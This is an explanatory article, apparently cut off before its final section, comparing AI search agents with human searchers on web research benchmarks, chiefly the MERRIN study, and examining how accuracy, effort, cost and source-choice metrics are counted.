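# AI search agents and human searchers compared: accuracy, time and effort on the open web

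## How search agents and people are tested on the same questions

A search agent is a large language model that answers a question by searching the web, opening pages and deciding for itself what to do next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots can work this way. Several research groups have given the same web research questions to search agents and to human searchers, meaning people with an ordinary browser and search engine and no AI help. They recorded accuracy, number of searches, pages opened, time and monetary cost for both. Most of these groups were building benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They used the human results to check whether people could solve the questions at all and to compare with the agents' scores.

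Published comparisons disagree about whether search agents or people are more accurate and which are more efficient, partly because they count searches and sources differently. A "search" can be one query or a bundle of five, and a "source" can be a page that somebody read or just a link in a list of results.

### The agent's loop

A search agent first decides whether to search at all. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat used web search on 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. An agent may therefore answer a question from the model's memory alone. To find out how much memory contributes, researchers ask the questions again in a closed-book test, with all tools removed.

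If the agent does search, it sends a query to a search engine, which returns a list of results, often ten, each with a title, URL and snippet of text. The list goes into the agent's working text, and the model then opens a page, rephrases the query or answers. Opening a page adds its content, or a summary of it, to the same working text. The model continues this way until it answers or hits a limit.

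An agent can also send several queries at once. Amani and colleagues distinguish these parallel "fan-out" queries from successive rounds, in which the model can use earlier results to write the next query. Four queries can therefore count as one step if the agent sends them together, or as four if it sends them one at a time. In the conversations that 613 users donated to the researchers, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent parallel queries within a round, while Claude sent one query per round and went through more rounds.

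### What an evaluator can see

Researchers get the fullest record of an agent's work when they build the agent themselves from a model, a search tool and a page-reading tool, because every query, result list and page passes through their own code. *GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 373 questions, gave its models one tool that returns the top ten Google results and another that fetches a page and has the same model summarise it. The model's reasoning between tool calls is harder to get because some providers withhold it. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of why search agents fail, used only open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) whose records include this reasoning.

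Native search is the search function that a provider builds into its own model, and here the provider decides what the evaluator sees.

- OpenAI, in its documentation of late 2026, logs three actions: searching, opening a page and searching within a page. The log includes the queries "usually (but not always)". On request it also lists every URL the model consulted, often more than the answer cites.
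- Google returns the queries and the cited URLs. In its own example the search result step holds only suggested searches for display, without the result list.
- Anthropic shows the query and the title and URL of each result, but encrypts the content. In tool versions from February 2026 on, Anthropic also lets the model filter results with code before reading them, so the results returned and the text read are no longer the same thing.

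A low page count for a native-search run may accordingly mean that the provider did not report the reading.

Commercial deep research products show the least about how they search. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* works in the background, often for several minutes, and delivers a cited report. The user can ask for a research plan beforehand and for summaries of the model's thinking. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) could not count this agent's queries or pages in *MERRIN*, a benchmark whose questions need images or video, because they had no detailed output to count from. Zhu and colleagues used OpenAI's own total for its deep research product and left the columns blank for Perplexity's and Google's search products.

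### The human test

The human searchers are mostly students. Wang and colleagues recruited five undergraduates for 50 of their 162 questions. Zhu and colleagues used 15 graduate students who specialise in information retrieval, the academic study of search. Results from such groups describe practised searchers, and the groups are so small that one unusually slow or careful person can move an average.

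Both studies ban AI help, which has become awkward to enforce now that search engines show AI summaries above their results. Wang and colleagues forbid chatbots and Google's AI Overviews by name. Zhu and colleagues tell their searchers to ignore the summaries, but these still appear on the screen, so the ban depends on searchers following the instruction.

A time cap is the point at which a searcher may or must stop. A generous cap tends to raise both human accuracy and average time, so neither figure means much without the cap. Wang and colleagues included no cap in their instruction sheet. They later calculated what accuracy would have been if answers that took more than five minutes had counted as wrong. This is not equivalent to a five-minute cap, because people who know they will be stopped may search differently. Agents have limits too, such as the 30 tool calls per question that Zhu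 and colleagues allowed.

A searcher's effort can be self-reported or logged by software. The students in *MERRIN* timed themselves in minutes and kept every tab open. Once they had an answer, they counted their queries from the browser history and listed each page they had opened, with its URL, its modality (text, image, video or audio) and whether it was relevant. This method is simple to set up but depends on honest and patient record-keeping. Zhu and colleagues wrote a browser extension that logs queries, result pages, clicks and timestamps. Their checkers sent sessions back to be redone if the searcher had begun before switching the extension on, or had left it running afterwards and recorded unrelated browsing. Spina and Trippas (2026), in *SearchLog*, have since released an extension for laboratory studies that also captures scrolling, tab switches, result rankings and any AI summaries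 on the page. Researchers can use such a log to work out page visits and reading time. They can also see which links were on screen but not opened, which self-reports leave out.

An ordinary browser gives people tools that the agent may lack. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) instead gave its human searchers the same keyword search engine as the agents, and the software timestamped every query. The searches covered a fixed collection of documents instead of the open web. This setup isolates search strategy better, but the results are a weaker guide to how well people search with familiar tools.

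### Measures of correctness

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Wang and colleagues use a language model to judge whether each response matches the reference answer, allowing a small margin on numbers. They checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. Exact match is stricter and gives credit only if the whole answer is identical to the reference answer, so a forty-row table with one wrong cell scores zero. Before comparing answers, Zhu and colleagues remove differences in capitalization, spacing, currency signs and similar formatting.

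Agents give different answers on different runs, so researchers often run them several times. Take N questions with k attempts at each, and let cᵢ be the number of correct attempts at question i. Then:

avg@k = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / (k × N)

pass@k = (number of questions with cᵢ ≥ 1) / N

When an agent attempts each question k times, avg@k is its average accuracy across the attempts, and pass@k is the share of questions it answers correctly at least once. With one attempt, both equal plain accuracy. With more, pass@k is never lower than avg@k and is often much higher, because it credits the agent for a right answer among several wrong ones. A user who does not know the answer could not tell which one to take. Wang and colleagues report avg@3, while Zhu and colleagues report pass@k under the name Best@k. A human searcher normally gets one attempt, so the agent's avg@k is the figure to compare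 with human accuracy.

### Measures of effort

Time is the number of minutes from reading the question to giving the answer. A search query is one request to a search engine. A page visit means opening one page or video to read or watch it. URLs encountered include every address shown to the searcher, opened or not.

Tool calls are the hardest to count consistently. A tool call is one request by an agent to a tool, but a single call may bundle several queries or pages. Liang and colleagues counted both tool calls and the operations within them in 1,243 failed runs by eight models. They counted a search call with three queries as one tool call and three "atomic operations", and a reading call with two URLs as one tool call and two operations. The average run had 36.7 tool calls, 25.8 for searching and 10.9 for reading, which contained 57.3 single queries and page requests.

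The number of operations per call also varies enough between agents to reverse their ranking. OpenResearcher averaged more calls than Kimi-K2.6 (40.4 versus 28.1) but less than half as many operations (36.8 versus 79.5). It had fewer operations than calls because some of its reading requests contained no URL and count as zero. A person types one query at a time, so a human query count should be compared with the number of individual queries an agent makes.

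Counting tool calls also requires a rule for failures and repeats. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, counts failed calls but not the provider's automatic retries, and separately counts the distinct URLs opened.

Models read and write in word fragments called tokens, which have no human equivalent. Most of the tokens in a search agent's run are web text. In the runs that Liang and colleagues collected, tool results made up 49.1 thousand of an average 65.1 thousand tokens. The number of tokens billed is usually higher than the number in the transcript, because the model processes the whole history again at each step. Models also split text into tokens differently, so small differences in their token counts are meaningless.

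An agent's dollar cost is the number of tokens it uses times the price per token, plus any search and page-fetching fees. The costs that Zhu and colleagues publish almost exactly match their token counts multiplied by their listed prices, so they evidently leave out those fees. The fees can matter, since Google charges $14 per 1,000 queries for native search on its newer models after a free allowance, and counts two queries in one request separately. A person's dollar cost is the time they spend multiplied by the wage the researcher assumes.

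### Measures of source choice

A gold source is a page, image or video that the question's authors recorded as evidence for the correct answer. Let S be the set of sources credited to a searcher and G the set of gold sources. Then:

precision = (sources in both S and G) / (sources in S)

recall = (sources in both S and G) / (sources in G)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. (Zhu and colleagues also use F1 to give partial credit for the contents of an answer, not its sources.) These scores depend on which pages S includes. If S contains only the pages a searcher opened, precision measures how well the searcher chose them, but if it contains every URL encountered, precision mostly measures how many results the search engine listed, since ten links per query will always include many that nobody needed.

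### One question, counted both ways

An invented example is the question "How many arches does the bridge have on the coat of arms of the town where the engineer of Skarn Point lighthouse was born?" The reference answer is "3". The three gold sources are a heritage register that names the engineer, a biography that gives the birthplace, and an image of the coat of arms.

A person searches for the lighthouse and opens an unhelpful tourist page, then the register, which names Edith Calloway. A second query leads to an obituary that gives her birthplace, Venby. A third brings up the coat of arms, and the person opens the image, counts the arches, and writes "3 arches" after six minutes. The three result lists contain 26 different URLs, including the biography, which the person never opens.

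The agent sends one search call with three queries about the lighthouse, then one reading call for the register and the tourist page. It sends a second search call with two queries about Calloway and reads the biography. Its final search call has one query about the arms. A snippet in the results includes "a bridge of four arches", and the agent answers "4" after two minutes without opening the image in the same list. It has encountered 42 different URLs. One of two further runs gives the right answer.

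| Measure | Person | Agent, first run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to a judge | yes | no |
| Correct within five minutes | no | no |
| Exact match | 0 ("3 arches" is not "3") | 0 |
| avg@3 and pass@3 | one attempt only | 33% and 100% over three runs |
| Minutes | 6 | 2 |
| Tool calls | none | 5 |
| Search queries | 3 | 6 |
| Page visits | 4 | 3 |
| Queries and page requests together | 7 | 9 |
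| URLs encountered | 26 | 42 |
| Modality of pages opened | 3 text, 1 image | 3 text |
| Precision, recall, F1 over pages opened | 50%, 67%, 57% | 67%, 67%, 67% |
| Precision, recall, F1 over URLs encountered | 12%, 100%, 21% | 7%, 100%, 13% |
| Tokens billed | none | 58,000 in, 2,000 out |
| Dollars | 2.00 | 0.22 |

The person's cost is based on an assumed wage of $20 an hour. The agent's cost is 14 cents for tokens, at an assumed $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, plus 8 cents for six queries at Google's rate.

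The obituary was good evidence, but it lowers the person's precision because the question's writers had not recorded it. The agent has higher precision if we count pages opened, but the person does if we count URLs encountered. Comparing the person's opened pages with the agent's encountered URLs would give 50% for the person and 7% for the agent, a much wider gap than using either measure for both.

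## Students and Gemini agents on questions that need images or video

MERRIN, published by Wang and colleagues in April 2026, tests whether a search agent can find and use evidence that is not text. Each of its 162 questions needs at least one image, chart, video or recording. Five undergraduates answered 71.4% of a random sample correctly, and the best agent scored 40.1% on the full set. The students' lead is too large to attribute to chance, although its size is uncertain. The evidence is weaker for the paper's claims that agents spend more effort than people and that people make better use of extra time.

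### Writing and filtering the questions

Six people with a background in language technology wrote the questions. They wrote 120 from scratch and built the other 42 by adding a step to questions from two older benchmarks, SealQA (noisy and conflicting search results) and ChartMuseum (reading charts). The questions average 25 words and two gold sources each.

A question's wording may not reveal what kind of source holds the answer. One question is in which year Safari overtook Internet Explorer in global market share, according to StatCounter data. The evidence is a chart, but the question does not mention one, so the searcher has to work out that they should look for a chart. Most of the questions (73.5%) are difficult because the searcher must both combine facts from several sources and choose between sources that conflict.

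Reviewers checked that text alone was not enough to answer each question. They split the question into sub-questions and tried to answer each one with a text-only Google search. Then they searched again, up to 20 times, with the correct answer in the query to find any text that revealed it. A question passed if it had at least one sub-question whose answer neither round found in text. The reviewers rejected about 39.5% of the candidate questions at first, and the writers repaired 45.3% of those. This check does not rule out correct answers from memory or lucky guesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 24.7% of the questions correctly without a search tool.

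The reviewers also tested each question on ChatGPT with web browsing, and revised or dropped any that it consistently answered correctly. They did not run a similar check with people, so the selection may favour the students. The effect on the agents in the human comparison is indirect, because those agents used Gemini rather than ChatGPT.

### The agents

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in up to three settings. In the first, the model had no search tool. In the second, it used its provider's native search, which could not process video or audio. In the third, it powered Agentic Multimodal Search, an agent the researchers built with the open-source toolkit smolagents. The agent could search Google, look for videos, read pages including their images, and watch YouTube videos.

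This multimodal agent's page reader and video viewer both run on Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model, and pass their output to the main model. When the main model is Gemini 3.1 Pro, it therefore relies on the lighter model's description of a video instead of processing the video directly.

The table gives average accuracy over three runs and the average number of search queries per question. It leaves out the two smallest models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, which scored 10.5% and 16.1% as multimodal agents.

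| Model | No search | Native search | Queries, native | Multimodal agent | Queries, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1% | not available | – | 23.3% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 9.9% | 12.6% | 37.7 | 31.9% | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.0% | 15.6% | 38.6 | 31.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12.8% | 20.6% | 19.2 | 26.3% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 31.7% | 44.1 | 32.9% | 14.8 |
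| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.5% | 28.8% | 34.9 | 39.9% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 29.0% | 35.8 | 40.1% | 8.6 |
| Gemini Deep Research | – | 33.3% | not reported | – | – |

Accuracy depended heavily on the tools. Across the six models that ran in all three settings, average accuracy was 17.3% without search, 23.1% with native search and 33.7% as a multimodal agent. GPT-5.4-nano rose from 12.6% with native search to 31.9% as a multimodal agent, which put it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with native search.

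Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score, 40.1%, practically level with Gemini 3 Pro. Its accuracy was 55.2% on questions where it only had to combine sources, 57.1% where it only had to resolve a conflict, and 34.5% where it had to do both.

The models tested did not include the full-size GPT-5.4 or any version of Claude, so the top score of 40.1% may not have been the highest an agent could reach in April 2026.

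### The students' results

The students reported their own times, queries and page visits. They were told to write "Unanswerable" if they gave up and to check each answer against a second source where possible, which adds to their time and page visits. Wang and colleagues compared the students with Gemini 3.1 Pro in two settings.

| Measure | Students | Multimodal agent | Native search |
|---|---|---|---|
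| Accuracy | 71.4% | 40.1% | 30.9% |
| Correct within five minutes | 59.2% | 34.0% | 29.6% |
| Average time in minutes | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Search queries | 2.9 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Page visits | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| URLs encountered | not recorded | 63.6 | 34.9 |

### How certain the accuracy gap is

The students' accuracy of 71.4% matches 35 correct answers out of 49, and the five-minute score of 59.2% matches 29 out of 49. Fifty answers could not give 71.4%, because 35 correct would be 70% and 36 would be 72%. One answer therefore seems to be missing from the count. If it were wrong, the students' accuracy would be 70%.

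A sample of 49 leaves a wide margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true accuracies that fit a result of this kind. For an observed accuracy p on n questions, its limits are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The students' 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from about 58% to 82%. The agent's 40.1% corresponds to 65 of 162 questions, and its interval runs from about 33% to 48%, so the two do not overlap. The interval for the students' lead, calculated from these two intervals by Newcombe's method, is about 15 to 44 percentage points.

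The real uncertainty is larger because the formula treats the 49 answers as independent, but they came from only five students. If the students divided the questions evenly, each answered about ten, so one student getting all ten right instead of five would raise the group's accuracy by about ten points.

The human test also used only 50 of the 162 questions, while the agent's 40.1% is its average on all of them. Wang and colleagues drew the 50 at random, so they should not be systematically easier, but chance alone could make the agent's score on them up to about 11 points higher or lower. The researchers don't report that score, though they could calculate it without running anything again because the agent had already answered those questions.

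### Whether the agents used more effort

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents "consume more resources" than people. The multimodal agent did send about three times as many queries as the students, but it took the same time and opened only slightly more pages (3.5 against 2.9). Native search finished in just over half the students' time. The paper doesn't give costs in dollars.

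Some of the counts are also inconsistent within the paper. In the main results, the multimodal agent averages 8.6 queries and 2.9 page visits, the same number of visits as the students. In the comparison with the students, the agent's figures are 9.1 and 3.5.

The discrepancy is much larger for native search, with 35.8 queries per question in the main results and 9.8 in the human comparison. Native search used either three or twelve times as many queries as the students, depending on which figure is right. The lower figure may count search calls rather than individual queries, but that would not explain why accuracy also differs, at 29.0% in the main results and 30.9% in the human comparison. The 29.0% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and no three runs with that average and spread can include one at 30.9%. The figures in the human comparison therefore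 probably come from a separate run.

The argument that agents are wasteful therefore depends mostly on query counts. A person has to type each query and look through the results, while an agent can send nine and still finish in four minutes. Wang and colleagues also attribute the agents' lower accuracy to poor source choice and too much reliance on text, which are separate from how much effort they used.

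### Whether people gain more from extra time

The students answered 59.2% of the questions correctly within five minutes and 71.4% overall, a gain of 12.2 points. The multimodal agent gained 6.1 points and native search gained 1.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that people use additional time productively while agents get little from it.

However, the researchers applied the five-minute limit only after the experiment, so nobody got extra time. The "gain" is the share of all questions that a searcher answered correctly after the five-minute mark. This was 6 of 49 questions for the students and about 10 of 162 for the multimodal agent.

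The students' gain is twice the agent's in percentage points, but they also started from a much higher score. Relative to the five-minute score, the two gains are close:

- students: 12.2 / 59.2 = about 21%
- multimodal agent: 6.1 / 34.0 = about 18%

The students did better than the agent if all questions without a correct answer at five minutes are counted. They went on to get 6 of 20 right (30%), while the agent got 10 of 107 (9%). But these totals include questions that the searcher had already answered wrongly by then and stopped working on, so they do not measure what happened when a searcher kept going.

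Testing the claim requires knowing the accuracy of attempts that lasted more than five minutes, but the paper does not report how many there were. If 12 of the students' attempts and 20 of the agent's took that long, both were right on half of them. If the numbers were 8 and 40, the students were right on 75% and the agent on 25%, and the claim would hold.

The students' times are also approximate. The instruction sheet gives "2 min" and "4 min" as examples of what to enter, so rounding could put an answer on the wrong side of the limit. Counting two of the six late correct answers as on time would cut the students' gain from 12.2 to 8.2 points.

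Native search had little opportunity to show a gain, since its average run lasted only 2.3 minutes.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at different levels of "thinking effort", a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts or answers. Going from no thinking to the highest level raised accuracy by 8.6 points for the multimodal agent, 6.8 points with native search and 3.1 points without search. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that agents gain little from additional computation, although the experiment used a different model and varied the amount of reasoning rather than the time spent searching.

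### Over-exploration

Wang and colleagues call it over-exploration when an agent keeps searching through conflicting or loosely related pages without settling on an answer. They measured it by counting runs that ended without an answer. Gemini Deep Research timed out on 33.1% of questions, after searching for up to 15 minutes. The two Gemini Pro models with native search returned nothing on 12.7% of questions because they exceeded a limit on tool calls. The rate was 3.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers conclude that more capable agents are more likely to over-explore.

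These counts depend on the time limits. In documentation from late 2026, Google gives Deep Research a maximum of 60 minutes and expects most tasks to finish within 20. The 15-minute limit appears to be the researchers' own, and it would stop some runs that the product is designed to complete, though Google's limits may have been different when the researchers ran their tests. Google recommends the agent for long reports such as market analyses, and estimates that a typical task uses about 80 search queries and costs $1 to $3. An agent built for long reports may well keep reading after it has enough for a one-word answer. The timeouts alone are therefore not enough to tell whether an agent was unable to find the answer or just needed more time.

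The unfinished runs have a large effect on the scores. If they counted as wrong, which the paper does not state outright, Deep Research correctly answered about half of the questions it finished (33.3 / 66.9), which were probably the easier ones. Counting only finished questions also raises the Gemini Pro models with native search from about 29% to 33%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 31.7% to 33%. Flash's lead in that setting therefore comes almost entirely from the Pro models' empty responses.

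The researchers attribute the lower rates to the Flash and Flash Lite models sending fewer queries. This is true of Flash Lite, which sent 19.2 per question, but Flash sent 44.1, more than either Pro model, and rarely hit the limit. The error code behind the empty responses may help explain this. According to *tooManyToolCalls constant*, a programming reference page on pub.dev, the code means that the model called too many tools consecutively and the system ended the run. A model that puts several queries into each call could therefore send more queries in total and stay under the limit.

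The limit also affects smaller models. In July 2026 a developer on Google's forum reported that a newer Flash model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, kept failing on long research requests when using the same two Google tools as the MERRIN tests, one for searching and one for reading pages. Telling the model to search less did not help, but Gemini 3 Flash completed an equivalent request. This is one user's experience, but it suggests that the failures depend partly on how a particular model interacts with Google's limit, as well as on how capable the model is.

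### The students' mistakes

Wang and colleagues sorted the students' wrong answers into four types:

- Wrong count (43%): the student found the right source but miscounted slightly, for example by one album cover or one second of video.
- Right source, wrong detail (29%): the student read a value from the wrong moment in a video, for example, or answered a different part of the question.
- Partial or imprecise answer (14%): the student was on the right track but too vague, as with "conservation law" instead of "conservation of charge".
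- Other (14%): the answer was simply wrong.

These shares match 6, 4, 2 and 2 of the 14 wrong answers implied by a score of 35 out of 49. They also match 3, 2, 1 and 1 out of seven, which would be the counts if the other seven entries were "Unanswerable" and the researchers left those out. Either way, each type covers at most six answers.

On their project page, Wang and colleagues add up the first three types and state that 86% of the errors involved the correct source. They infer that MERRIN is difficult more because exact details are hard to extract than because sources are hard to find. This seems right for the students, and many of their errors were near misses. If the two imprecise answers had counted as correct, the students' accuracy would have been about 76%.

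This is less clear for agents, because the researchers did not sort the agents' wrong answers this way. In the closest analysis, they checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate answers on 50 two-step questions. When it failed, its first mistake was in the first step in 57.7% of cases and in the second step in 42.3%. The researchers interpreted the first-step failures as trouble identifying the initial evidence. But an agent can also get an intermediate answer wrong by misreading the right page, so these figures don't show how often Gemini had found the correct source. They also don't show how many of its final answers were off by one, as the students' often were.

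### Newer models

The MERRIN project page lists the same ten models as the paper. Researchers have since tested newer models on other questions that involve images and video. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (August 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven public benchmarks other than MERRIN. *GroundedVDR* (October 2026) tested eight agent systems and three human experts on 100 new questions that combine a video with web research.

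*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) provides one indirect sign of progress since Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compared that model with newer ones on 423 questions in 13 languages. About 64% of the questions need evidence other than text. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 25.5% correctly, and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 31.7%. The questions differ from MERRIN's and are deliberately very hard, so these scores cannot be converted into MERRIN scores or compared with the students' 71.4%.

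## Do the Gemini results show poor source selection and over-reliance on text?

Wang and colleagues attribute the students' lead over the Gemini agents largely to the agents' poor choice of sources and over-reliance on text. Gold sources made up 38.1% of the students' sources and 1.8% of the multimodal agent's. Text made up 53.2% of the students' sources, 87.0% of the multimodal agent's and 96.2% of native search's.

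The precision figures are based on counts of different things for people and for the agent, and most of the 21-fold difference disappears when the same things are counted for both. The text shares probably have the same problem. In a more informative experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave the agent the right sources, and it still scored far below the students. This suggests that the agent loses more accuracy in reading and combining evidence than in choosing sources. Native search was further handicapped because it could not watch video.

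### What the precision figures count

Wang and colleagues recorded an average of 2.0 gold sources per question. The students listed everything they opened, so their precision covers 2.9 opened sources per question:

gold sources opened ≈ 2.9 × 38.1% ≈ 1.1

The caption of the results table describes the agent's precision as covering "visited URLs" too. The agent visited 3.5 pages per question, but with that number the published precision and recall contradict each other:

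gold sources visited ≈ 3.5 × 1.8% ≈ 0.06

recall ≈ 0.06 / 2.0 ≈ 3%

The published recall is 61.4%. The figures only fit together if the precision covers all 63.6 URLs that the agent encountered, including search results that it never opened:

gold sources encountered ≈ 63.6 × 1.8% ≈ 1.1

recall ≈ 1.1 / 2.0 ≈ 57%

Rounding and the method of averaging could explain the remaining few points. Wang and colleagues attribute the agent's high recall to "the sheer volume of URLs encountered", which supports this reading.

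The number of URLs also looks like a count of search results. The agent searched through Serper, a service that passes Google results to programs. MiroMind AI's own search tool, which also uses Serper, returns ten results per query by default, according to the company's documentation. At that rate, the agent's 9.1 queries would return 91 results, which could plausibly include 63.6 different URLs.

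The students and the agent therefore each reached about 1.1 gold sources per question. The students had opened theirs, but the agent's may only have appeared in a list of results.

### Precision under a common rule

The students' precision over URLs encountered can be estimated from their 2.9 queries. With ten results per query and no repeats, they would have seen 29 URLs:

students' precision over URLs encountered ≈ 1.1 / 29 ≈ 3.8%

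This assumes that their result lists contained no gold sources except the ones they opened. If the lists contained all 2.0 gold sources, precision would be 6.9%. Repeated results would raise both estimates, and result pages with more than ten links would lower them.

The agent's precision over the pages it opened is missing. Its recall of 61.4% means it could have opened at most about 1.2 of the 2.0 gold sources per question. Its precision could therefore range from zero, if it opened none of them, to about 35%, if 1.2 of the 3.5 pages it opened were gold sources. It presumably opened some, since its accuracy was 15 points higher than that of the same model without search.

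| Sources counted | Students | Multimodal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 38.1% (published) | 0% to about 35% (estimate) |
| All URLs encountered | about 4% to 7% (estimate) | 1.8% (published) |

The agent's upper limit is close to the students' score. It would even be slightly higher, at about 42%, if calculated with the 2.9 visits per question that the paper reports for the agent in its main results. Each of these estimates is one published average divided by another, so an average taken question by question could differ somewhat.

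The students' precision over URLs encountered is two to four times the agent's, rather than 21 times. Even this smaller difference is weak evidence of how well each chose sources, because it mostly reflects the agent's larger number of queries.

The students' own labels of "relevant" and "not relevant" would be a fairer measure than gold sources, because good pages that the question's writers had not recorded would also count. Wang and colleagues do not report these labels.

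To settle this, the researchers would need to publish which URLs the agent opened on each question and how many of them were gold. They built the agent, so they should be able to get this information from its tool calls. They could roughly reconstruct the students' result lists by repeating the queries in the browser histories, although Google's results change over time. Until then, the data are compatible with the agent being either much worse than the students at choosing pages or nearly as good.

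### Accuracy with the right sources supplied

Wang and colleagues also directly measured how better sources affect accuracy. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the gold sources in three ways and compared its accuracy with its accuracy in ordinary open search.

| Setting | Web search | Reading tools | Accuracy over three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open search | yes | yes | 40.1% | 2.8 |
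| Gold sources added to every list of results | yes | yes | 43.4% | 3.8 |
| Gold sources only | no | yes | 45.5% | 2.3 |
| Gold sources supplied directly | no | no | 47.7% | 2.0 |

In the second setting, the agent still had to pick the gold sources from the other results. In the third, it received only the gold URLs but had to decide whether to open them. In the last, the researchers put the videos, images and page contents directly into the model's input, and the model answered in a single pass.

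With perfect sources, the model's accuracy rose by 7.6 points to 47.7%, a gain of about 12 of the 162 questions. The students led the agent by 31.3 points, so better sources would close about a quarter of the gap. The model still scored well below the students, who had to find their own sources. Its 95% interval, calculated with the Wilson formula used for the earlier scores, is about 40% to 55%, while the students' interval starts at 58%.

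The "gold sources only" setting removed every irrelevant result, so precision over the supplied URLs rose to 100%, as did recall, but accuracy increased by only 5.4 points. This is difficult to reconcile with the paper's statement that the gap is "largely due to" source selection and reliance on text. Wang and colleagues conclude from the experiment that reasoning is the more pressing problem, and their abstract includes both explanations.

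The individual steps are too small to interpret separately. With three runs per setting, the standard error of the difference between two averages is:

√(s₁²/3 + s₂²/3)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The first step is 3.3 points with a standard error of 2.7, the second is 2.1 with 2.6, and the third is 2.2 with 1.8. Each could be chance variation between runs. The total of 7.6 points has a standard error of 2.0 and is much harder to explain that way. The experiment thus supports a modest benefit from perfect sources, but it does not confirm the researchers' more specific claim that irrelevant results "actively degrade" the agent's reasoning.

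### What the experiment leaves open

Better sources alone could add more than the 7.6 points that Wang and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the loss from search failures. The last setting changed the sources, but it also took away the tools and the chance to work in several steps. The model could not look at a video again with a narrower question, or search for background missing from the gold sources. Losing these options may have lowered its score and so hidden part of the gain from better sources.

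In the last setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the advantage of processing the images and videos itself instead of relying on Gemini 3 Flash's descriptions. The researchers interpret the final 2.2-point gain as a sign that the agent had sometimes relied on titles and snippets instead of opening the gold sources. That would be a clear case of over-reliance on text, but the gain could also have come from no longer using the lighter model's descriptions. Counting how often the agent opened each gold source would separate the two explanations.

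"Reasoning" also covers several kinds of failure here. The paper's example of a reasoning error is an agent that finds the right lecture video but takes the third equation instead of the first. Most people would call this a mistake in watching the video. The distinction matters in practice because misreading a chart calls for better vision, and drawing the wrong conclusion from a correctly read chart calls for better logic.

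Some of the difficulty may come from how Gemini processes video. According to Google's documentation, Gemini models extract one frame per second by default. Details that appear for less than a second can fall between frames, which would make brief events hard to count. Google now offers a mode in which the model moves through the video and adjusts the frame rate to the question, and reports about 7% higher quality on long videos. The mode works on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and on Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, none of which Wang and colleagues tested. Google still recommends the fixed rate for exact detail throughout a short clip.

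Wang and colleagues provide two smaller pieces of evidence that non-text material is hard to use. The agent's accuracy was about 45% when such material supplied either an intermediate fact or the final answer, and 28.0% when it supplied both. In their analysis of 50 two-step questions, the published percentages correspond to 26 failures, 11 of which began in the second step. In 7 of those 11, the final answer had to come from an image, video or recording. Neither result shows whether the agent misread the material or never opened it.

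### What the text shares count

The modality shares look like a simple comparison of what people and agents chose to read:

| Sources | Text | Image | Video or audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold sources | 31.4% | 35.9% | 28.8% |
| Students | 53.2% | 18.5% | 28.2% |
| Multimodal agent | 87.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Native search | 96.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Tables presumably make up the remaining 3.9% of the gold sources. Compared with the gold sources, the students also used a larger share of text, about half the share of images, and almost exactly the same share of video.

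The shares for the students refer to sources they opened. The paper is inconsistent about what the agents' shares refer to. The table's caption uses the term "accessed content", but the main text gives almost the same breakdown for the agent (87.7% text, 6.8% images and 5.5% video and audio) and calls it "retrieved evidence", which could include unopened search results.

The shares seem to include unopened results, judging by the native search figures. Native search made 0.1 recorded page visits per question, or at most 24 visits over 162 questions after allowing for rounding. One image among 24 sources would be 4.2%, so the published image share of 3.8% cannot come from so few visits. Three runs together could contain enough visits, but the native search figures in this comparison seem to come from a single separate run. The shares fit better with the 34.9 URLs that native search encountered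 per question.

If the multimodal agent's shares follow the same rule, they apply to its 63.6 URLs and amount to about 55 text pages, 5 images and 3 videos per question. The students opened 1.5 text pages, 0.5 images and 0.8 videos. The agent would then have had more videos available than the students watched, but among far more text pages. If the shares instead apply to its 3.5 visits, the agent opened about one video for every six or seven questions, which would be strong evidence that it neglected videos.

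Ordinary search results are mostly text, whether a person or an AI agent sends the query. The students' results probably were too, but nobody recorded them. Search engines also make videos harder to choose. They present videos mainly through text such as titles and tags, while the evidence is often in the pictures (*Video-Browser*, 2025). A title can match the query without showing whether the video contains the answer.

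Sources may also have been labelled inconsistently, since a web page with a chart could count as text or as an image. The question writers labelled the gold sources, and the students labelled what they opened. Wang and colleagues do not explain who or what labelled the agents' URLs, which would number about 10,000 for one run of the multimodal agent. An automatic rule that classified every ordinary web page as text would exaggerate the agents' preference for text.

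A fair comparison would need the modality of each source the agent opened, labelled the same way as the students' sources. It would also help to know how often a gold video appeared in the agent's search results but the agent opened a text page instead.

### Unable to watch or choosing to read

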